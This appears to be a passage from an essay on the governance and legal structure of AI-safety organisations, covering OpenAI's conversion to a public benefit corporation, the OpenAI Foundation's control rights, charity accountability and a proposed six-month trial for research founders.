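Low caps are also hard to combine with venture capital, because venture investors rely on a few very large successes to pay for their failures. A cap of three times the investment would suit a foundation or a lender better. Even a high cap may not last if the company needs more money. In late 2024, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company adopted a more conventional structure without caps. OpenAI had two years to do so, according to Engadget. The non-profit could have insisted on keeping the caps, but OpenAI might then have had to repay the money and find other investors.

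### What OpenAI's foundation can still do

OpenAI's first plan for the conversion would have taken control of the company away from the non-profit. In April 2025 a group of former employees and outside experts asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, they argued that the non-profit's board had a duty to its charitable purpose that the attorneys general could enforce, whereas a PBC's directors would have to balance that purpose against shareholders' interests. OpenAI gave up that part of the plan in May.

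OpenAI completed the conversion in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the new public benefit corporation but has much more power than an ordinary shareholder with that stake. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI sets out the terms.

The foundation holds a special class of shares that lets it appoint and remove all the company's directors. The company needs the foundation's approval to change its stated mission, be sold or issue nearly any new shares that carry votes for directors. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own risk limits.

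The California Attorney General can enforce these terms. The foundation must give him 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or mission, and must pay for any experts he hires to review the change. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent. The company must also publish a report on its progress every year, which the Delaware statute doesn't require of a PBC.

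On paper this is far stronger than the ordinary duty to balance interests. The main weakness is that nearly the same people run both organisations. *OpenAI Report Card*, which the company's critics published a year after the agreement, reports that only two of the foundation's 11 directors are not also on the company's board. The agreement required no more than two. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors who serve on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

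Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen went further, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. He was describing OpenAI's past, and the new structure had only just begun, but the foundation still has to show that it will overrule the company when doing so is expensive. The chief executive normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to step in to stop a release he has approved.

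One of the two separate directors is Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI and joined the committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked people to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. Since he has said this openly, he is at least likely to ask difficult questions on the committee.

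In November 2023, the directors of OpenAI's non-profit used their strongest power and dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Employees revolted, investors put pressure on the company, and he returned four days later. Most of the directors who had voted against him left. The episode shows that directors need the support of employees and investors, who can leave. It doesn't show how a decision about safety would have gone, because an independent review later found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety.

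That lesson applies to small companies too. If eight of a start-up's ten engineers would leave with the founder, the board can't really dismiss her. Directors of a small company might have an easier time in other ways, because fewer outsiders have billions of dollars at stake.

The rest of OpenAI's arrangement is harder for a small company to reproduce. Delaware's attorney general spent a year reviewing the conversion of one of the world's most valuable charities. Neither state is likely to look as closely at a ten-person charity that wants to sell software to a new company. Its founders would have to protect the charity voluntarily, for instance by getting an outside valuation, as Apollo did, or by leaving the decision to directors with no stake in the new company, as Ought did.

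### Who can hold a non-profit to its purpose?

A charity's directors have no shareholders whose profits they must weigh against its purpose. Delaware also bars non-profit corporations that have no shares from merging with a PBC, so founders can't use a merger to turn donated assets into their own shares.

Few people can take a charity to court for neglecting its purpose. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Members of the public usually can't sue, and neither can most donors unless they attached conditions to their gifts. An attorney general may act if a director sells the charity's software cheaply to a friend, but is very unlikely to intervene when a research group chooses a less useful alignment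 project.

In practice, a research charity answers mainly to whoever will fund it next year. This may be good for safety if the funder understands the work, but a charity with only one large funder can drift from its purpose much as a company does. For example, a group might get 80% of its budget from a foundation that is more interested in repeating published experiments than in studying how automated research goes wrong. The group's researchers might think the second topic matters more but still propose the experiments, telling themselves they need to keep the team together. This is the same motivated reasoning Hobbhahn worries about, except that the researchers are seeking a grant rather than a sale.

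The charity has broken no law, and outsiders might not notice. Giving up profits removes one reason to cut corners, as the theory of contract failure predicts, but it doesn't give anybody else a say in how the charity is run. Neither the researchers who use its tools nor the people it hopes to protect elect its board.

Charities have to tell the public more than private companies do. Most must file an annual tax form that describes their mission, activities and finances. A scholar writing in Mint noticed that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from the description of its mission in one of these forms. A small PBC could make a similar change in a report that only its shareholders receive.

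A charity's founders can reduce their dependence on one donor by seeking several funders and multi-year grants. They can also appoint directors who don't work for the charity or its funders, and let those directors publish their disagreements. These board measures resemble Apollo's mission seats and have the same limitation, since a director who objects may still be outvoted.

Choosing to be a charity also doesn't permanently hold an organization to its safety purpose. OpenAI was a charity when it created its for-profit subsidiary. To change its legal form, it did at least have to negotiate with two states and leave the foundation a large stake. A charity that only changes its research topics faces no such obstacle.

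### A six-month trial

Founders often have to choose between these imperfect arrangements before they know whether their research can become a product. Hobbhahn suggests a six-month trial that would let them choose afterwards, with the funder's money becoming shares or a donation depending on their choice. They would start a PBC only if they found that the product would both sell and improve safety. He says several programmes, including Catalyze Impact and Seldon Lab, already come close to this.

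Suppose a foundation gives ten teams $300,000 each, or $3 million in total. Four teams start companies, and the foundation's grants to them convert into a 5% stake in each. If one company is eventually worth $60 million and hasn't issued more shares, the foundation's stake is worth $3 million, which pays back the whole programme. The other six teams carry on as non-profits, and the foundation has supported their research as it might have done anyway.

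Such an arrangement could have helped Coordinal, which changed its planned form midway through a funding round and lost its chance of a grant. It would not have solved Coordinal's later problems, because six months is enough to build a prototype and talk to customers but probably not to fund the work that follows.

A venture investor gets nothing back from teams that become non-profits, so it has a reason to push every team to become a company. A foundation that is content with either result would put less pressure on teams, provided its staff don't need the programme to make money.

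Six months of sales also can't show whether a monitor that catches accidental leaks would catch deliberate deception, so the trial needs to test safety as well as demand. The founders could agree on both tests with the funder at the start, and ask someone with no stake in the company to judge the results. If they wait until the end, they may already have customers, and so an incentive to believe that whatever those customers want is good for safety.
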